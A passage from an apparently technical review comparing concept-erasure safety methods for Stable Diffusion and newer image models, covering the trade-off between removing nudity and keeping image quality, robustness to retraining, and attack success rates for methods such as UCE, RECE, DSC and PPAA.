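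Replacing SalUn's adherence score in the SPQR formula with the share of GenEval performance it kept (0.298) lowers its combined score from 0.809 to 0.56. The exact figure means little because the calculation mixes results from two models, but the drop shows how much SalUn's score depends on a metric that gives partial credit to images without the requested object.

AdvUnlearn has the same problem, with an SPQR adherence score of 0.953 despite large losses on structured tests. Its overall SPQR score is low anyway because of retraining, so the weak adherence test affects its ranking less.

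### Whether safety has to cost usefulness

Koma and colleagues' 17 models show only a weak trade-off between removing nudity and preserving composition, although the paper describes it as consistent and gives striking examples. The rank correlation between removal and average composition score is about −0.33, which could easily be chance with so few models. Six models removed all the nudity, and their losses in composition ranged from 2.8% to 83.7%. MACE removed less nudity than ACE and lost far more composition.

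ACE, which the other three studies leave out, removed nudity for 199 of 200 prompts with no average loss on T2I-CompBench++ and a slight gain on GenEval. ResAlign's utility variant removed all of it with a loss of 2.8%. These two results show that a method can remove nearly all nudity without a large average loss in composition, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

An average can hide losses in particular skills, though. ACE's score for 2D spatial relations fell by 31%, and a 9% gain in texture helped offset this in the average. The fall is only 0.037 points, but users may need that skill.

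Results are worse on harmless prompts close to the erased concept. On the nudity prompts rewritten to be harmless, ACE lost 14.7% and ResAlign's utility variant lost 11.4%. UCE lost 1.8% while removing 93.5% of nudity, and Receler lost 4.0% while removing 95%. Every method that removed more than 95% lost at least 11% on these prompts. So achieving the last few percentage points of removal may do more damage, but mainly to pictures of people and other subjects near the erased concept. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that some damage is unavoidable when concepts overlap. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 95% and 100% removal is ten images and the scores for the rewritten prompts have no published margins of error.

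ACE's good results also cover only part of what a joint evaluation should measure. None of the four studies tested ACE on violence, attackers' prompts or retraining, or evaluated it with TIFA. ResAlign did well when its inventors tested it after harmless retraining, but they used far less training than SPQR does. SPQR does not include ResAlign, so ResAlign's resistance to long retraining or to training on Arabic and Hindi captions is unknown. These studies also report no GenEval or TIFA result for ResAlign.

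SAGE is a separate counterexample for text encoders, since it kept nearly all of the base model's TIFA score while blocking almost all attacks. It has no SPQR result either. Methods can therefore avoid the trade-off on some pairs of measurements, but none has yet been shown to avoid it on all four properties at once.

### Why some edits outlast retraining

Alam and colleagues suggest that RECE, UCE and MACE do well because their edits are "distribution-aware", meaning they change harmful output while keeping the model's other output close to the original. Ordinary retraining would then have little to repair and would be less likely to undo the edit.

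The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It doesn't measure how far each edit moves the model from its original distribution, or vary this distance while keeping everything else fixed. Some of the descriptions also fit the methods poorly. For example, the paper describes UCE's objective as "contrastive", but UCE solves a least-squares problem with no contrastive term.

MACE is a doubtful example of a durable method. After retraining on general data, it ranks seventh of eleven for robustness, behind ESD and SPM. It leads only on multilingual data, and only because it scores 0.979 for Arabic. Over the other three languages it averages 0.681, below RECE's 0.784.

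The published results allow a rough test of the explanation. If a method leaves the model close to its original distribution, retraining on everyday photographs should change the model's FID only slightly, so methods with smaller FID changes should be more robust. Across the eleven methods, the rank correlation is 0.34, in the predicted direction but too weak to be much evidence for the explanation.

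Two methods account for most of the mismatch between FID change and robustness. MACE's FID changed the least, by 0.8, but its robustness is mediocre. EraseDiff's FID improved by 217, which means the erasure had badly damaged the model, yet EraseDiff is more robust than MACE. On artistic and medical data, it scores slightly above RECE (0.865 against 0.855). A method can evidently do severe damage to the original distribution and still prevent the model from generating harmful content after retraining.

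A simpler explanation for UCE's resistance to retraining may be that it had less safety to lose. That explanation fits RECE less well, because RECE removed 97.5% of nudity and resisted retraining even better. A proper experiment would apply one method at several strengths, choose versions that remove equal amounts of nudity but differ in their distance from the base model, and retrain each several times.

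### Methods from 2026

Some recent methods correct the image during generation without changing the model's weights. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), or DSC, adds such a correction to two existing safeguards, SLD and SAFREE. Both can overcorrect when harmful and harmless parts of an image overlap, or stop too early and leave harmful content in the image. DSC therefore selects the type of correction at each denoising step.

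For each candidate correction, with direction $g$, DSC calculates three numbers:

$$\pi=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(g,d^-)\big),\quad \kappa=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(h,d^+)\big),\quad \eta=\max\big(0,\cos(g,h)\big).$$

Here $d^-$ is the current evidence of harmful content, $d^+$ is the evidence of the harmless content the user asked for, and $h$ is the direction that preserves that content. A high $\pi$ means the correction matches the harm, a high $\kappa$ means it is compatible with the request, and a high $\eta$ means it overlaps with the preserving direction. DSC discards candidates whose $\kappa$ is too low, whose $\eta$ is too high, or that act on too little of the picture. It then uses the remaining candidate with the highest $\pi$. If none remains, the original safeguard acts alone.

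These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where attack success is the share of MMA-Diffusion prompts that produced nudity:

| Set-up | Attack success | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD with DSC | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

DSC makes both safeguards much safer and improves their FID, but lowers their CLIPScore by about 0.6 points. Across seven categories of harm, adding DSC to SAFREE reduced the average rate of inappropriate images from 15.3% to 8.8%. DSC adds only 0.16 seconds per image.

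The loss in usefulness is less certain. SAFREE with DSC has a CLIPScore 3% below the base model's, and neither CLIPScore nor FID can rule out a larger loss on structured tests. The comparison with RECE looks especially doubtful because *Decoupled Safety Control* reports an FID for RECE about 9 points worse than the base model's, whereas Koma et al. and Yousaf et al. each found a difference of less than 0.3.

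Benign fine-tuning can't erase DSC's correction, because the correction lies outside the model's weights, but it might change the model enough to make the correction less effective. Anyone who runs the model can also leave DSC out.

The method by Chatthee and colleagues, called PPAA, does change the weights. Besides moving the target's keys and values away from their originals, it limits how far they can drift from a generic stand-in, such as "person" for Barack Obama. If $p_e$ is the embedding of the target and $p_g$ that of the stand-in, training penalises the model whenever

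$$\frac{\cos(Wp_e,\,W_0p_g)}{\cos(W_0p_e,\,W_0p_g)} < 0.4,$$

where $W_0$ and $W$ are the matrices before and after the edit. The target should therefore keep at least 40% of its original similarity to the stand-in. Using a ratio lets the same limit work for targets that start out close to their stand-in and for those that start further away.

After PPAA was used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model still produced it for 8% of prompts without an attack, compared with 41% after UCE. An attack called CCE succeeded 20% of the time against PPAA, 79% against UCE and 4% against STEREO. But STEREO changed the model's images for everyday captions far more than PPAA did, with a CMMD distance from the base model's images of 139.5, compared with 1.4 for PPAA. A different attack, UnlearnDiff, raised PPAA's failure rate to 83%, so PPAA's resistance depends heavily on the attack.

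PPAA's main results cover removal, attacks and closeness to the base model's images, while DSC's cover removal, FID and CLIPScore. SAGE adds structured tests of adherence. The main experiments for all three leave out retraining on harmless data, although it could undo the effect of the two methods that edit weights.

### How much depends on old models

All the comparisons between studies above are based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. SPQR has results for eleven methods on version 1.5, but only four on Stable Diffusion XL and two (ESD and UCE) on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. RECE's first place in SPQR is therefore based only on version 1.5, as are the SPQR results for MACE and SalUn.

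UCE still ranks above ESD where newer results exist. On Stable Diffusion 3, UCE has an SPQR score of 0.930 and ESD 0.813, mostly because UCE is more robust to retraining (0.850 against 0.559). UCE's safety score also rises with each newer model, from 0.926 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.952 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.955 on FLUX. Without scores for the unmodified models, however, we cannot tell whether UCE works better on the newer models or whether those models produce fewer harmful images on their own.

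DSC has one test on Stable Diffusion 3, which covers only nudity, and the results are encouraging. DSC reduced the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack from 27.8% with SAFREE alone to 3.8%, while CLIPScore fell only from 31.2 to 30.8.

PPAA's preliminary test on FLUX covered three targets: Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. A classifier still recognised the target in 1% of PPAA's images and 33% of UCE's. ESD removed all three targets, but its images were about six times as far from the original model's as PPAA's were. The test included no nudity or violence, so it provides no direct evidence about safety.

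Results on old models may not carry over to newer ones. Moon and colleagues found Mickey Mouse in only 1.1% of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images after using UCE to erase him. Chatthee and colleagues report that UCE failed to erase him at all on FLUX. Their 33% average is what one would expect if UCE had removed the other two targets completely and left Mickey Mouse untouched.
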